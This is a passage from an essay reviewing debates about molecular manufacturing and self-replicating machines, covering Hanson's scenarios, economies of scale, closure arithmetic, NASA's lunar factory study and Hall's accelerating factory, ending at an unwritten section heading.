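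Burkhead also argued that people who owned "genie machines", which can make anything on request, would go back to trading with one another. Burkhead compared these owners to the barons of early feudal Europe, whose estates made their own food, clothes, tools and houses, most of them not very good. Suppose one owner needs an hour to set up a machine for furniture and four hours for clothes, while a neighbour needs four hours for furniture and one for clothes. Working alone, each spends five hours on setup. If each does only the easier job and makes enough for both, each spends about one hour. They also get better at their jobs the more they specialise.

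This argument depends on the machines taking some effort to use, as Burkhead acknowledged. The post's example was a home computer, which could in theory produce a word processor for its owner, but only after a great deal of programming and testing. That example is weaker now that AI systems can write working programs from a plain description. The neighbours in the example could also trade designs instead of goods, with each doing the easier set-up and sending the other the file. Both would still specialise, but all the manufacturing would happen at home. Burkhead's argument therefore supports specialised designers more strongly than specialised factories.

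### A long list of conditions

In *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, Hanson (1996) tried to spell out what the enthusiasts on the list were assuming. They imagined a device that could turn ordinary surroundings into feedstock, scan any object up to the size of a house, plan how to build it, build it with few errors, and repair or replace itself. If the device could copy itself in under a year from the materials on an acre of land, nearly every landowner could have one within a hundred copying times. Most people could then live on their own plots, using free designs.

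Hanson accepted that somebody could eventually build the device, but he doubted the other conditions the scenario requires. There would have to be enough land for everyone, with the sunlight and air still available, and ordinary people would have to be able to afford it. Copyright on the designs would have to be weak, and free designs nearly as good as private ones. Small general machines would have to be nearly as efficient as distant specialised ones. Taxes and the cost of defending the land would have to be low, and people would have to prefer an isolated plot to a city. If each of these roughly eight conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all of them would hold about one time in six.

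This is a strong argument against a world of self-sufficient households, but it is less relevant to how quickly self-replicating manufacturing would arrive. Strict copyright, for example, would stop households from copying the machine, but it would help the company that owned the design keep its rivals out. Hanson addressed speed separately in a 1996 reply to Dan Clemmensen. He accepted that better nanotechnology would help to make still better nanotechnology, but said this did not imply fast change, because designing, testing and marketing all take time.

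Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, saw the idea of the self-sufficient household as part of a wider habit among futurists, who he thought expected too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, in space colonies and artificial intelligence as well as in manufacturing. Cells make most of what they need internally, and until a few centuries ago most people lived in small groups that did the same. Trade among specialists has since made people far richer, but he suspected that human minds had never got used to depending on so many strangers. He did not think self-sufficient machines were physically impossible, but he argued that small producers that trade remain far ahead of isolated ones as both become more capable.

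Hanson also estimated the possible savings. Manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of GDP, and the physical capital used in it accounted for about 5 percent. Control over atoms would directly lower only the cost of that capital. If the capital became free and nothing else changed, the saving would be 5 percent of GDP, which an economy growing at 3 percent a year gains in less than two years. If all manufacturing became free, the saving would equal five or six years of growth. To get the larger saving, the machine would have to handle quality control, waste and breakdowns without human help, which Hanson thought would require far better artificial intelligence than existed at the time.

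Phoenix (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, replied that these figures left out too much. A nanofactory would have to be fully automatic, because people could not repair an assembly line five microns long, so it would save labour as well as equipment. It would also save transport, warehousing and the cost of late deliveries, which firms now pay at every stage from raw material to finished product. Phoenix was right that the 5 percent figure is too low for such a machine. Both figures also leave out the increased use of machines as they become cheaper. If excavators and laboratory equipment cost a hundredth as much, builders and researchers would use many more of them, and the benefit would appear outside manufacturing.

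*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an exchange about automation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said that a process repeated trillions of times has to run without people. He compared this to a chip, where nobody could supervise each transistor. But he expected automation to come gradually, as it had in DNA sequencing, with human operators looking after larger and larger systems until some systems no longer needed them. Hanson agreed, and added that full automation would not have to be local, since different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to one another.

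### Five assumptions

Hanson separated cheap computers, home factories and self-copying machines, which enthusiasts tended to treat as parts of one event. He posted a short version of his analysis, *Social Implications of Nanotech* (2003), to the Extropians' later mailing list before presenting it at a US government workshop. *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* gives the full version. Each of its five scenarios adds an assumption to the ones before, so the scenarios become less likely and more dramatic.

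Atomic precision means only that manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This might bring smaller and cheaper computers, better sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants. The effects on society would depend on the particular products.

The next assumption is that general-purpose plants displace most specialised ones. Hanson compared this to general computers displacing most specialised signal-processing circuits. The specialised circuits were faster and used less energy, but general computers got cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and writing a program was easier than designing a new circuit. General plants would need the same advantages over specialised ones. A plant could be more or less general; it might make most consumer goods, most furniture or just most kinds of mattress. If general plants displaced specialised ones, products would become more varied and change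 more quickly, and factory workers' skills would be less tied to one kind of product.

Under local production, small general-purpose plants in or near homes would do most of the manufacturing. They would need to be almost fully automatic, even when something went wrong. Most of the cost of transport and factory labour would disappear, leaving the costs of energy, materials, waste disposal, rent on the plant, design, marketing and regulation. Hobbyists could design products, as they already write software. Hanson thought a company that owned the technical standards for the plants would be very powerful, as Intel and Microsoft were in personal computing.

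Over-capacity means the local plants are so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do. Running one another hour then costs almost nothing in equipment, and most of a product's price covers its design and marketing, as with music or software. Hanson suggested that sellers might offer "lifestyle packages", in which customers would spend most of their income on the right to use a large collection of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars.

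The final assumption is self-reproduction, in which a local plant can copy itself in much less than a year. It is the only one of the five that Hanson associated with a sudden change. It could give a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage" to the first company or military power to achieve it. The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive production was just beforehand. Its suddenness would depend on the copying time, the first group's lead time and whether designs that could use the cheaper production were ready. The 2003 version mentioned only the copying time.

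The advantage of owning a self-copying plant depends heavily on what production cost just before the plant arrived. Suppose the plant can make a tool for $1. Its owner has a hundredfold cost advantage if the tool cost $100 the day before, but only a twofold advantage if ordinary nanofactories had already cut the cost to $2.

Phoenix argued that any nanofactory big enough to use would already be good at making more of itself, because the first one would have to grow from microscopic size by repeated doubling. He also thought competition would soon shorten a slow doubling time. If one company needed two years to reach full size, another could spend a year improving the design and then reach full size in one year, by doubling about every six days. Clemmensen (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, agreed that self-reproduction would follow almost automatically from atomic precision and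 general-purpose plants. Hanson replied that there might still be an important delay, since the design problem could be very hard.

During such a delay, home machines might be as common as laser printers, as J. Storrs Hall expected in the Foresight Institute post on limited nanofactories, but still depend on industrial plants for their programmable molecular equipment. This is plausible because a general-purpose machine can be flexible and still be unable to make one or two of its hardest parts, and its makers would have good commercial reasons to keep those parts to themselves. Phoenix allowed for a gap of anywhere from three months to, at a guess, ten years between the first molecular manufacturing and general-purpose production. A three-month gap would leave Hanson's sudden advantage nearly intact, but after ten years of nanofactory-made computers, rivals would have seen the technology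 coming and much of the cost saving might already have happened.

### Big plants and small plants

In December 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked why people expected home production at all. His post *Whither Manufacturing?* (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) traces the expectation to the personal computer. In the 1970s, many experts expected everyone to share time on a few huge computers, because calculations were cheaper on bigger machines. They overlooked how much trouble it is to administer a shared machine. People bought personal computers to avoid this, even though each calculation cost them more. Hanson thought that futurists had overgeneralised from this example and now expected everything to become personal and local. He noted that computing was already becoming less local again.

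According to Hanson, no general law favours either large central plants or small local ones. Large central plants are often cheaper, especially close to their main inputs. Local plants save on transport, deliver sooner and can offer more variety. It is easier to avoid regulation with a small plant and to win subsidies with a large one. If copyright is weak, as it usually is for manufacturing methods, a company may prefer selling parts made in its own plant to selling the recipe. Some manufacturers could not sell the recipe anyway, because they don't fully understand how they achieve their quality.

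The one numerical rule in the post concerns bulk materials such as chemicals. The amount that a plant can process depends on the volume of its vessels, while the cost of building and running the equipment depends more on their surface area. A cubic tank ten times as wide as another holds 1,000 times as much but needs only about 100 times as much steel. So equipment cost grows roughly as capacity to the power 2/3:

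cost = k × capacity^(2/3), and cost per unit of output = k × capacity^(−1/3)

where k is a constant. A plant 1,000 times larger costs 100 times as much, so the equipment cost of each unit is a tenth of what it was.

Suppose a small local plant's equipment costs $1 for each kilogram it makes. A central plant 1,000 times larger makes the same product with equipment that costs 10 cents a kilogram, but delivery adds 30 cents. Materials, energy and labour cost the same at both. Suppose equipment then becomes cheaper by the same proportion at both plants, while delivery stays at 30 cents.

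| Local plant, per kg | Central plant, per kg | Central plant with delivery | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.40 | Central |
| $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.35 | Central |
| $0.33 | $0.03 | $0.33 | Equal |
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.31 | Local |

In the bottom row, the central plant's equipment still costs a tenth as much per kilogram as local equipment, but that now saves only nine cents, less than the cost of delivery. Cheap equipment can therefore make local production worthwhile even though economies of scale remain.

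The exponent of 2/3 is approximate. Chemical engineers often use 0.6 for a quick estimate, and the true value varies with the kind of equipment. The choice of exponent makes little difference in this example. The local plant becomes competitive when its equipment cost falls to 32 cents a kilogram with an exponent of 0.6, 40 cents with 0.8, and 60 cents with 0.9. The delivery cost matters more. If it were only 5 cents, the central plant would still be cheaper in the bottom row, at 6 cents against 10.

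A nanofactory might not follow the rule. Phoenix's design gets its output from a huge number of identical fabricators, and doubling the output requires twice as many. Their cost would grow in direct proportion to capacity, giving an exponent of 1 and no saving from size. Pipes, pumps, cooling equipment and feedstock purification would still be cheaper per unit of output in a larger factory. The overall saving would depend on their share of the total cost, which nobody has worked out.

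Differences in energy use could easily outweigh all of this. Clemmensen warned that buying from a specialised plant might be cheaper if a general-purpose one used more energy. Phoenix's early nanofactory would use nearly $20 of electricity per kilogram, so a specialised plant that used 2 percent less would save about 40 cents, enough to pay for the 30-cent delivery. Phoenix answered such comparisons by imagining a nanofactory in a convenience store, which sells too many different things, in quantities too small, to justify a special machine for each. He expected the nanofactory to make most of them faster than a truck could bring them. That is plausible for a mature machine that runs on cheap power, but much less so for an early one like Phoenix's.

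### Replies from the other side

Yudkowsky accepted most of Hanson's post. His main addition was that a household could meet many of its needs with "nanoblocks" that rearrange themselves on demand, so a chair might become a table without a trip to a factory. He thought this would make production more local and design more global. It would also change the calculation in the table, because the owner would pay for the blocks once and use them thousands of times. The blocks could come from a large central plant, since they would all be alike and need delivering only once.

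In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky pointed out that special-purpose chips do many jobs much faster than general ones, and that sending data costs almost nothing. Yet the typical computer did its own work on a general processor and a graphics chip instead of sending hard jobs to specialised chips elsewhere. He suggested that if general machines were the norm in computing, where shipping was nearly free, they might also become the norm in manufacturing, though he said this proved nothing. The example has become weaker since 2008, because much computing is now done in large data centres full of specialised chips. Both arrangements have been common at different times, which fits Hanson's view that there is no general law.

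Research on power stations and other infrastructure challenges the case for big plants more directly. In *Small Modular Infrastructure*, Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013) argued that many small, mass-produced units can be as cheap as a few large ones. They found that manufacturers can generally save as much by making many small units, and getting better at it, as builders save by making one unit bigger. In American electricity generation, the main running-cost advantage of large units was that they needed fewer workers for the same output, an advantage that cheap automation could remove. Small units are also easier to move, to add one at a time and to switch off when demand is low.

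Under the two-thirds rule, a plant 1,000 times larger has a tenth of the equipment cost per unit of output. Learning can offset this advantage by making small machines cheaper as more are made. For the thousandth machine to cost a tenth as much as the first, the cost has to fall by about 21 percent with each of the roughly ten doublings in the number made. The average cost over the whole thousand would still be about 15 percent of the first machine's, because the early machines are expensive. At that rate of learning, a manufacturer would need to make a few thousand machines before the average fell to a tenth.

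Small units pay off only if there are enough orders. Gaster (2025), in *Small Modular Reactors*, is optimistic about small nuclear reactors but says they must reach sufficient scale before they can compete on cost with large reactors, renewables and fossil fuels. The cheapest way to build many identical units, even small ones, is usually in a big factory. Solar panels, for example, sit on individual roofs but come from enormous plants. The work of Dahlgren and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the machines people use could be small and local, but not much evidence that the factories making them would be. A self-copying machine would be an exception, because each household could in principle make the next household's machine, and every owner's experience could go into the shared design.

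In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle replied to critics who said that assemblers would be no better than ordinary manufacturing. They thought the comparison with existing goods was misleading, because people know the value of the products they already use but have little idea of the value of products that nobody has made. Their clearest example was computers. Chip makers scatter certain impurity atoms through silicon more or less at random, and chips would work much better if each atom sat in a chosen place. Merkle once had to explain this to the head of a government research organisation, who did not know whether such precision would help. The book also describes a one-kilogram memory that could hold something like 6 × 10^23 bits and might eventually cost between $1 and $1,000 to make.

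This is a good reply to the claim that assemblers would hardly matter, but it does not favour home production. Local production would matter least for the products that only a nanofactory could make. Shipping a kilogram of memory that valuable anywhere in the world would cost a tiny fraction of its price, so one plant could supply everyone, much as a few plants now supply most of the world's advanced chips.

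### What cheap goods would do to prices

Freitas's analysis of household nanofactories gives the most detailed picture of prices if local production prevailed. He added 70 cents a kilogram for feedstock to his estimates of equipment and overhead costs, for a total of about $1 a kilogram. At the time, bread and meat cost $3 to $5 a kilogram, a good pair of shoes about $100 and a laptop about $1,000. Freitas assumed that food and other goods that people use up quickly would become five times cheaper, and durable goods such as furniture and appliances a hundred times cheaper.

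These price cuts are enormous, but they would apply to less than half of consumer spending. In 2005, Americans spent 12.8 percent of their consumer budget on durable goods, 29 percent on non-durable goods, and the remaining 58.2 percent on services such as housing and medical care. Freitas assumed that the price cuts would be spread evenly over 20 years and that the price of services would rise by 4 percent a year, in line with the long-term trend. Overall prices would then still rise by 1.4 percent a year. By the end of the 20 years, services would account for 95.5 percent of consumer spending and durable goods for 0.1 percent.

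Goods came to nearly 42 percent of consumer spending, or about 29 percent of GDP. That GDP share is roughly double Hanson's 15 percent for manufacturing, mainly because shop prices also include the costs of farming, trucking, warehousing and retailing. A nanofactory at home could save much of those costs too, so Freitas's method supports Phoenix's complaint that Hanson's figure was too low.

The gradual result depends on the assumed 20-year timetable. If the same price cuts happened in two years while the price of services stayed level, a typical basket of purchases would become about 36 percent cheaper, or 20 percent a year. Prices in the United States fell much more slowly than that even in the Great Depression. Freitas expected up to 40 percent of workers to be in industries under pressure, and they would find it much harder to move to other work in two years than in twenty.

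The feedstock estimate is also sensitive to transport costs. Many designs for molecular manufacturing start from acetylene, a carbon-rich gas. Freitas calculated that the energy in its chemical bonds was worth less than $2 a kilogram, but acetylene sold for about $18, largely because the law requires special tanks to transport it safely. At that price, the home machine could still make laptops very cheaply, but its bread would be far too expensive. A plant next to the gas works wouldn't need the tanks. Avoiding transport costs like these is one reason factories are often built near their inputs.

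The novelist Damien Broderick had wondered whether anyone would pay to develop a self-copying machine, since investing in it might be like investing in a machine that counterfeits money. Hanson (2000) had no doubt that industry would develop it. De Beers might be able to buy up a cheap way to make diamonds because it dominated the diamond market, but no company dominated manufacturing as a whole. Stopping the machine would take at least as much cooperation among governments as the effort to limit nuclear weapons. Established firms could lock the nanofactories they sold, as Freitas expected, but they probably could not stop somebody from developing one.

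### Location and speed

The location of production does not determine how suddenly it would change, although enthusiasts often inferred a sudden revolution from home production and sceptics often inferred gradual change from big factories. Suppose that equipment costs in the two-plant example fall by 10 percent a year. After a little more than ten years, the two plants' prices meet at 33 cents a kilogram, and the local plant is cheaper from then on. A customer who switches when the prices meet saves nothing. The lowest available price falls by less than 2 percent a year before the switch and by 10 percent a year after it, but it never jumps. The switch would also come at different times for different goods, starting with products that are expensive to deliver and customers who live far from the central plant. A complete move from central to local production could therefore take decades and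 look gradual throughout.

If an invention instead made both equipment and delivery ten times cheaper overnight, the central plant's delivered price would drop from 40 cents to 4 cents, while the local plant's would be 10 cents. All production would stay in the central plant despite the sudden fall in price. A company with the first self-copying nanofactory might likewise keep every copy in one building beside a power station and ship the goods. This would let it guard the design, share the cooling equipment and start selling without waiting for anyone to install a machine at home.

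Hanson thought suddenness depended on the copying time, the lead time and the supply of designs, none of which concerns where the plants are. Economies of scale affect who could take part, since a technology that only works in billion-dollar plants has few owners. But few owners could mean either a slow, comfortable monopoly or a very fast expansion by one firm.

Aluminium, Freitas's own historical example, became much cheaper while being produced centrally. It cost $16 a pound in 1884. A cheap process that used electricity arrived in 1886, and by 1914 the price had fallen to 19 cents. Large smelters near cheap power made the metal, and households bought finished goods such as saucepans.

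## Models of machines that make only part of themselves

Of his five assumptions, Hanson expected only self-reproduction to bring a sudden advantage. A sudden advantage is less obvious if a plant can make only some of its own parts, whether half or all but a few. Von Neumann described a threshold, while Yudkowsky described a matter of degree. Simple arithmetic suggests that growth could have a threshold while cost changes gradually.

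### Von Neumann's minimum complexity

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann observed that two contradictory ideas about machines that build machines both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and apparently has to be, because it needs a full description of the product as well as the means of making it, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives a popular version of this argument, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated over the course of evolution.

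Von Neumann concluded that a machine below a critical size can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that size, construction "can become explosive", with each machine making others that are more complex and can do more. He had no good estimate of the critical size, but guessed that a machine built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach it.

The number depends on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that "copies" itself just by inserting a fuse in a second, otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann had warned against defining the parts so generously that no problem remains. His own parts were much simpler, but he too assumed a ready supply of them. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, his machine sits in a reservoir where all the parts it needs float in large numbers. A mathematical paper, *Copying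 versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), argues that no definition of self-reproduction can work if it ignores the information that the surroundings supply.

Von Neumann's threshold is about organising parts, and a machine could be well above it without making any of its own motors or switches. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he thought copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the minimum complexity that would let machines evolve. His result is a good answer to the claim that machines can only make simpler machines. It doesn't imply that an economy would change abruptly when engineers built a machine above the threshold.

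In one sense, industry as a whole is already above this threshold. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the engineer George Friedman's remark that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" They need people to run them, but as a group they have very high closure, much higher than a single firm's. A nanofactory or a robot colony would be new in having high closure while being small enough for one owner to control.

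### What the last few parts are worth

In *Total Nano Domination*, an essay from the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that self-replication comes in degrees. A system might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need "one last expensive computer chip". He also argued that no country would suddenly become the only one with self-replication. When the first country had machines that could copy themselves from raw surroundings, others would have machines that could do so from prepared feedstock, and others would be building some on assembly lines.

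This is a good argument about cost, but growth is different. Suppose that a machine costs $1,000 if its maker buys all the parts, and that outside suppliers can provide parts worth 1,000 whole machines a year. If the machines have closure c, each new one needs outside parts for only the remaining share, 1 − c. The same supply then stretches further:

machines added per year = 1,000 / (1 − c)

| Closure | Bought-in parts per machine | Machines added per year |
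|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | $500 | 2,000 |
| 90% | $100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | $10 | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | $1 | 1,000,000 |

Raising closure from zero to 90 percent saves $900 a machine, and further increases can save at most another $100. But the first 90 percent adds only 9,000 machines a year to the number suppliers can support, while going from 90 to 99 percent adds 90,000.

The real cost would level off even sooner, because a machine still needs energy, materials and machine time to make its own parts. If these parts cost a fifth as much as bought ones, the whole machine costs $600 at 50 percent closure, $280 at 90 percent and $208 at 99 percent. The last step saves only $72 but multiplies the possible growth by ten. The technology could therefore cross its cost threshold early, without much notice, and approach its growth threshold years later with very little change in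 price.

Whether the late growth would be abrupt depends on how closure rises. If it rises by one percentage point a year, possible output takes 90 years to grow tenfold, then nine years to grow tenfold again. It doubles in the year closure goes from 98 to 99 percent, which would look like a sudden takeoff. If engineers instead halve the bought-in share every two years, possible output doubles every two years throughout, with no jump. The second pattern is more plausible if engineers deal with the easy parts first, since each remaining point of closure is then harder to gain than the one before.

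### Limits the formula leaves out

The formula gives the most that suppliers can support, and a new population of machines would start far below that limit. Suppose each machine can build one copy a year and the owner starts with one. With 50 percent closure, the stock doubles every year for about 11 years, until there are 2,000 machines and the suppliers can't keep up. After that it grows by 2,000 a year. With 99 percent closure, the doubling continues for nearly 17 years, until there are 100,000 machines. The two populations would be the same size for the first 11 years, so a few years of rapid doubling would be poor evidence that a technology had crossed its growth threshold.

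Suppliers would also expand to meet this demand, but at any closure below 100 percent the stock of machines would eventually grow only about as fast as the suppliers. Higher closure would give the owner more machines and a longer period of fast growth before supply became the limit, but it would not permanently raise the growth rate.

Machines also wear out. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of settlements in space, relates the growth of a production plant to its output, the share of that output it reinvests, and the rate at which old equipment retires:

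growth rate = share reinvested × yearly output per unit of plant − yearly retirement

If a plant can make its own equivalent in a year, reinvests half of its output and loses a tenth of its equipment each year to wear, it would grow by 40 percent a year and double in about two years. If it reinvested only a tenth, it would not grow. Replacement machines also need outside parts, so if the supply of those parts is fixed, wear limits the total number of machines. If each machine lasts ten years, the limit is 100,000 machines at 90 percent closure and a million at 99 percent.

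A more serious simplification is that the formula treats outside parts as interchangeable, as if money saved on bearings could always buy more chips. If each machine, like the furniture-making cabinet described earlier, needs one special control chip, and only 5,000 of these chips are available a year, the owner can add only 5,000 machines a year, whether closure is 90 percent or 99 percent. That limit disappears once the machines can make the chip, though closure by value may have risen by only one percentage point. Growth would then change much more abruptly than the formula's smooth curve implies. The owner could make the change more gradual by redesigning the machine around a more common chip, or by paying chip makers to build another plant.

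Closure figures also depend on what is measured. A 100-kilogram machine with 1,000 parts and a price of $1,000 might make all of its own parts except a 50-gram circuit board that costs $100. Its closure would be 99.95 percent by mass, 99.9 percent by number of parts and 90 percent by value. Space engineers usually measure mass, because launch costs depend on it. On Earth, value is usually a better guide, since it reflects how hard the missing part is to make. The closure figure for RepRap, a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts, also depends on the measure used.

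None of these measures includes labour. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* described a former employer that had spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its production. Its robotic cells machined, cleaned and measured parts, and often ran unattended for six hours or more, but the company still needed people. If each new machine requires 50 hours of a skilled technician's time, the number of technicians limits growth even when the machines make every part.

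### The lunar factory

The most thorough study of closure came from NASA, which wanted factories on the Moon without the cost of launching them. In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells there. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the group found 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while 100 tons of machinery that copied itself would take less than 20. The following summer a team at the University of Santa Clara worked out what such self-copying machinery might look like.

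Their factory would begin as a 100-ton "seed" and make another 100 tons of its own components each working year. Robots would strip-mine the soil, extract metals and other materials, cast and machine the parts, and assemble them. About 22 of the 100 tons would be a roof of solar cells to power the copy.

The team estimated closure by asking how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. This number depended on how many chemical elements the design used.

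| Design | Elements | Soil per kg for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar seed factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average mix of materials used in the US | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Detailed mix used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, the first 2 to 14 kilograms of soil supplied more than 90 percent of what the factory needed. Nearly all the remaining digging was for small amounts of rare elements. The team concluded that a lunar factory might do better to import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth, as "vitamins". These results are the study's best evidence that closure would rise quickly at first and slowly at the end, which makes a sudden jump in growth less likely. However, they concern only the supply of elements, and a factory with all the right elements may still be unable to make a part such as a ball bearing.

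Making the parts is a further problem because each task the factory can't do requires another machine, which has parts of its own. The team reasoned that the list of parts never ends if each part requires, on average, more than one new kind of part to make it, and is finite if the average is less than one. The list's length follows the same pattern as the closure formula. Starting with 1,000 kinds of part, an average of 0.5 new kinds for each gives a total of 2,000, and an average of 0.99 gives 100,000. A modest simplification of the design could therefore make the smallest complete factory much smaller, though the team did not know how small it could be.

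Their development plan shows how broadly the word "self-replicating" can apply. In the first stage, a computer with mechanical arms would assemble a second computer and arms from finished circuit boards and joints. A newspaper could accurately have reported a self-replicating robot at this stage, even though closure would have been close to zero. Next, the machine would work from separate chips, motors and gears. In the last stage, it would build the machines that make those parts.

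Robert Frosch, who ran NASA, said in 1979 that the technology already existed and that development might take a decade or so. The agency's next leadership did not fund the plan, so all the figures are paper estimates, and the team described its numbers for the seed as crude.

### The price of vitamins

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* also reports that several early studies of manufacturing in space arrived at 90 to 96 percent closure. Those figures are probably too high for a self-copying factory, because the plants would have made products such as solar cells rather than copies of themselves. Friedman pointed out that 96 percent closure would cut the mass sent from Earth by a factor of 25, or 1 / (1 − 0.96).

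If every new factory needs parts from Earth, shipments must grow as fast as the number of factories. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a workshop's plan for a 37-ton installation on the Moon that could copy itself in 90 days, and a similar plant in orbit. Each copy of the orbital plant would apparently need 7 tons of parts from Earth, and seven doublings in about two years would raise the orbital plants' throughput to 300,000 tons a year. The first doubling would require 7 tons of parts, but the seventh, from 64 plants to 128, would require 448 tons in the same 90 days. A later article in *Space Solar Power Review* compared a plan in which a tenth of each copy's mass came from Earth with "pure self-reproduction", which would import nothing for its copies and cost less.

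More recent plans raise closure in stages. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with equipment that cannot fully copy itself, controlled remotely from Earth, and working up to full closure. Landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years could leave 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots if manufacturing went faster. The mass of machinery differs more than 250-fold between these cases, so the plan's growth is very sensitive to its assumptions. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* also describes a useful intermediate period, in which robots put up tanks, towers and solar arrays long before they can make the working parts inside imported equipment.

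Nearly everyone puts microchips at the top of the list of vitamins, the parts a self-replicating machine can't make for itself. Friedman noted that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips, so a factory that made its own would be far heavier. Freitas and Merkle accepted this for machines of ordinary size but argued that molecular machines would avoid the problem. They estimated that a chip-making machine has about 35,000 times the mass of its product, so at one chip a minute it would need 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. Drexler's proposed molecular arm has about 50 parts, so it is only about 50 times as heavy as an average part. At a million atoms a second, it would place its own weight in four seconds.

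If the arm works, this is a strong argument that a nanofactory would not depend on one enormous, specialised plant. But the comparison leaves out the purified molecules, working tips, power and instructions that somebody has to supply to the arm, and any of these could become the nanofactory's vitamin. Freitas and Merkle also offered Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit as an early case of nearly full closure, because it took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out cars. However, a self-replicating complex would have had to produce another River Rouge.

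### Machines in the desert

In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt applied the idea to the Earth, where air is available and people can easily reach a factory to repair it. They had been discussing how to turn carbon dioxide into solid rock. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, the process needed so much machinery that buying it would bankrupt anyone, so they decided that the machines would have to build copies of themselves.

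One proposed system was a colony of small robots, called auxons, on a grid of electrified ceramic track in a desert. Some would scrape up dirt and carry it to ovens at temperatures of up to 2,300°C, which would separate out the ten most common elements. Others would make those elements into machine parts, solar cells and more track. The colony would double in size every three to six months, so it could grow from one square kilometre to a million in 20 doublings, or five to ten years.

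Lackner and Wendt kept to common elements because, as the NASA figures suggest, a design that needs rare ones has to process far more dirt, which takes energy and slows growth. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that they did not show full closure. They listed what desert soil contains, but not what the robots, ovens, sensors and chip-making plant would be made of. They also gave no closure percentage, so nobody can work out how many imported parts a colony covering a million square kilometres would need. Their doubling time is best read as an estimate for a colony whose imported parts always arrive on time.

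There is still little to replace such guesses. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models growth in the number of humanoid robots and separates the usual manufacturing of robots by people and companies from robots helping to make more robots. The model takes the first process from a scenario for adoption between 2025 and 2050. According to the paper, the strength of the second is "presently unmeasured".

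### Hall's accelerating factory

All these plans have a fixed design that copies itself at a steady rate. The NASA team noticed that even a fixed design could multiply faster if its copies cooperated. If each factory spends a year building its own replica, there are 512 after ten working years. If they all work on one replica at a time, each new factory starts helping sooner, and there are about 12,000. Growth is still exponential, but the stock multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of 2.

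Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, also let the machine's design change. A machine's copying time is the number of operations needed to build it, divided by the number it can perform each second. Adding a second identical arm doubles both numbers, so the copying time stays the same. A specialised station can be simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm, so adding one shortens the copying time, as long as there is enough work to keep it busy.

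Hall compared two extreme designs to show how large the effect might be. A single molecular arm of ten million atoms, placing 100 atoms a second, would copy itself in about 28 hours. A system of 100 specialised assembly lines would contain two trillion atoms, 200,000 times as many, but would copy itself in two milliseconds, 50 million times as fast. These were offhand estimates, but their direction is consistent with the ordinary economics of specialisation.

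A simple replicator should therefore make only a few copies of itself before the group builds something better. Hall calculated that the best time to switch is when the existing machines total about 69 percent of the size of the new machine. Before then the group has too few builders, but waiting longer wastes time on machines that will soon be obsolete.

In his example, each design is 5.8 times as large as the last and copies itself in half the time. The first machine makes two generations of copies, for a total of four, and the four build one machine of the second design. This takes about 100 hours. The second design does the same in 50 hours, the third in 25, and so on:

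100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... = 200 hours

However many designs there are, the total never exceeds 200 hours, a little over eight days. Hall called this "Zeno's Factory", after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about endless series of ever smaller steps. In exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the one before. Here each step takes half as long, so the size of the newest machine rises towards infinity at a fixed date:

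size = starting size × (200 / hours remaining)^2.5

Each time the remaining hours halve, the machine becomes 5.8 times as large.

No physical machine could follow this curve for long. Hall expected supplies of materials, energy and instructions to become a limit soon after the 25th design, which would copy itself in a few milliseconds. Heat would probably become a limit earlier. If the example's figures hold throughout, the 25th machine would weigh about 400 grams. With the energy that Phoenix allowed for each atom, it would use some 35 gigawatts while copying itself, as much as 35 large power stations produce.

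A shortage of designs would end the acceleration sooner still. To build 25 kinds of machine in eight days, the engineers would need all 25 designs finished and tested at the start. If each design took a month, the sequence would last about two years. The newest machines could keep copying themselves until the next design was ready, so growth would still be exponential and would speed up with each new design. The acceleration would depend on how fast the engineers worked, and each design would be harder than the last because the machine would be 5.8 times as large.

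Hall later guessed in the Foresight Institute post on limited nanofactories that once people had a nanofactory as complex as the one Anissimov described, they would be within a month of replacing the Earth's entire infrastructure. He named the supply of designs as the most important constraint but did not estimate how long the designs would take.

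## What partly self-replicating technologies have done so far

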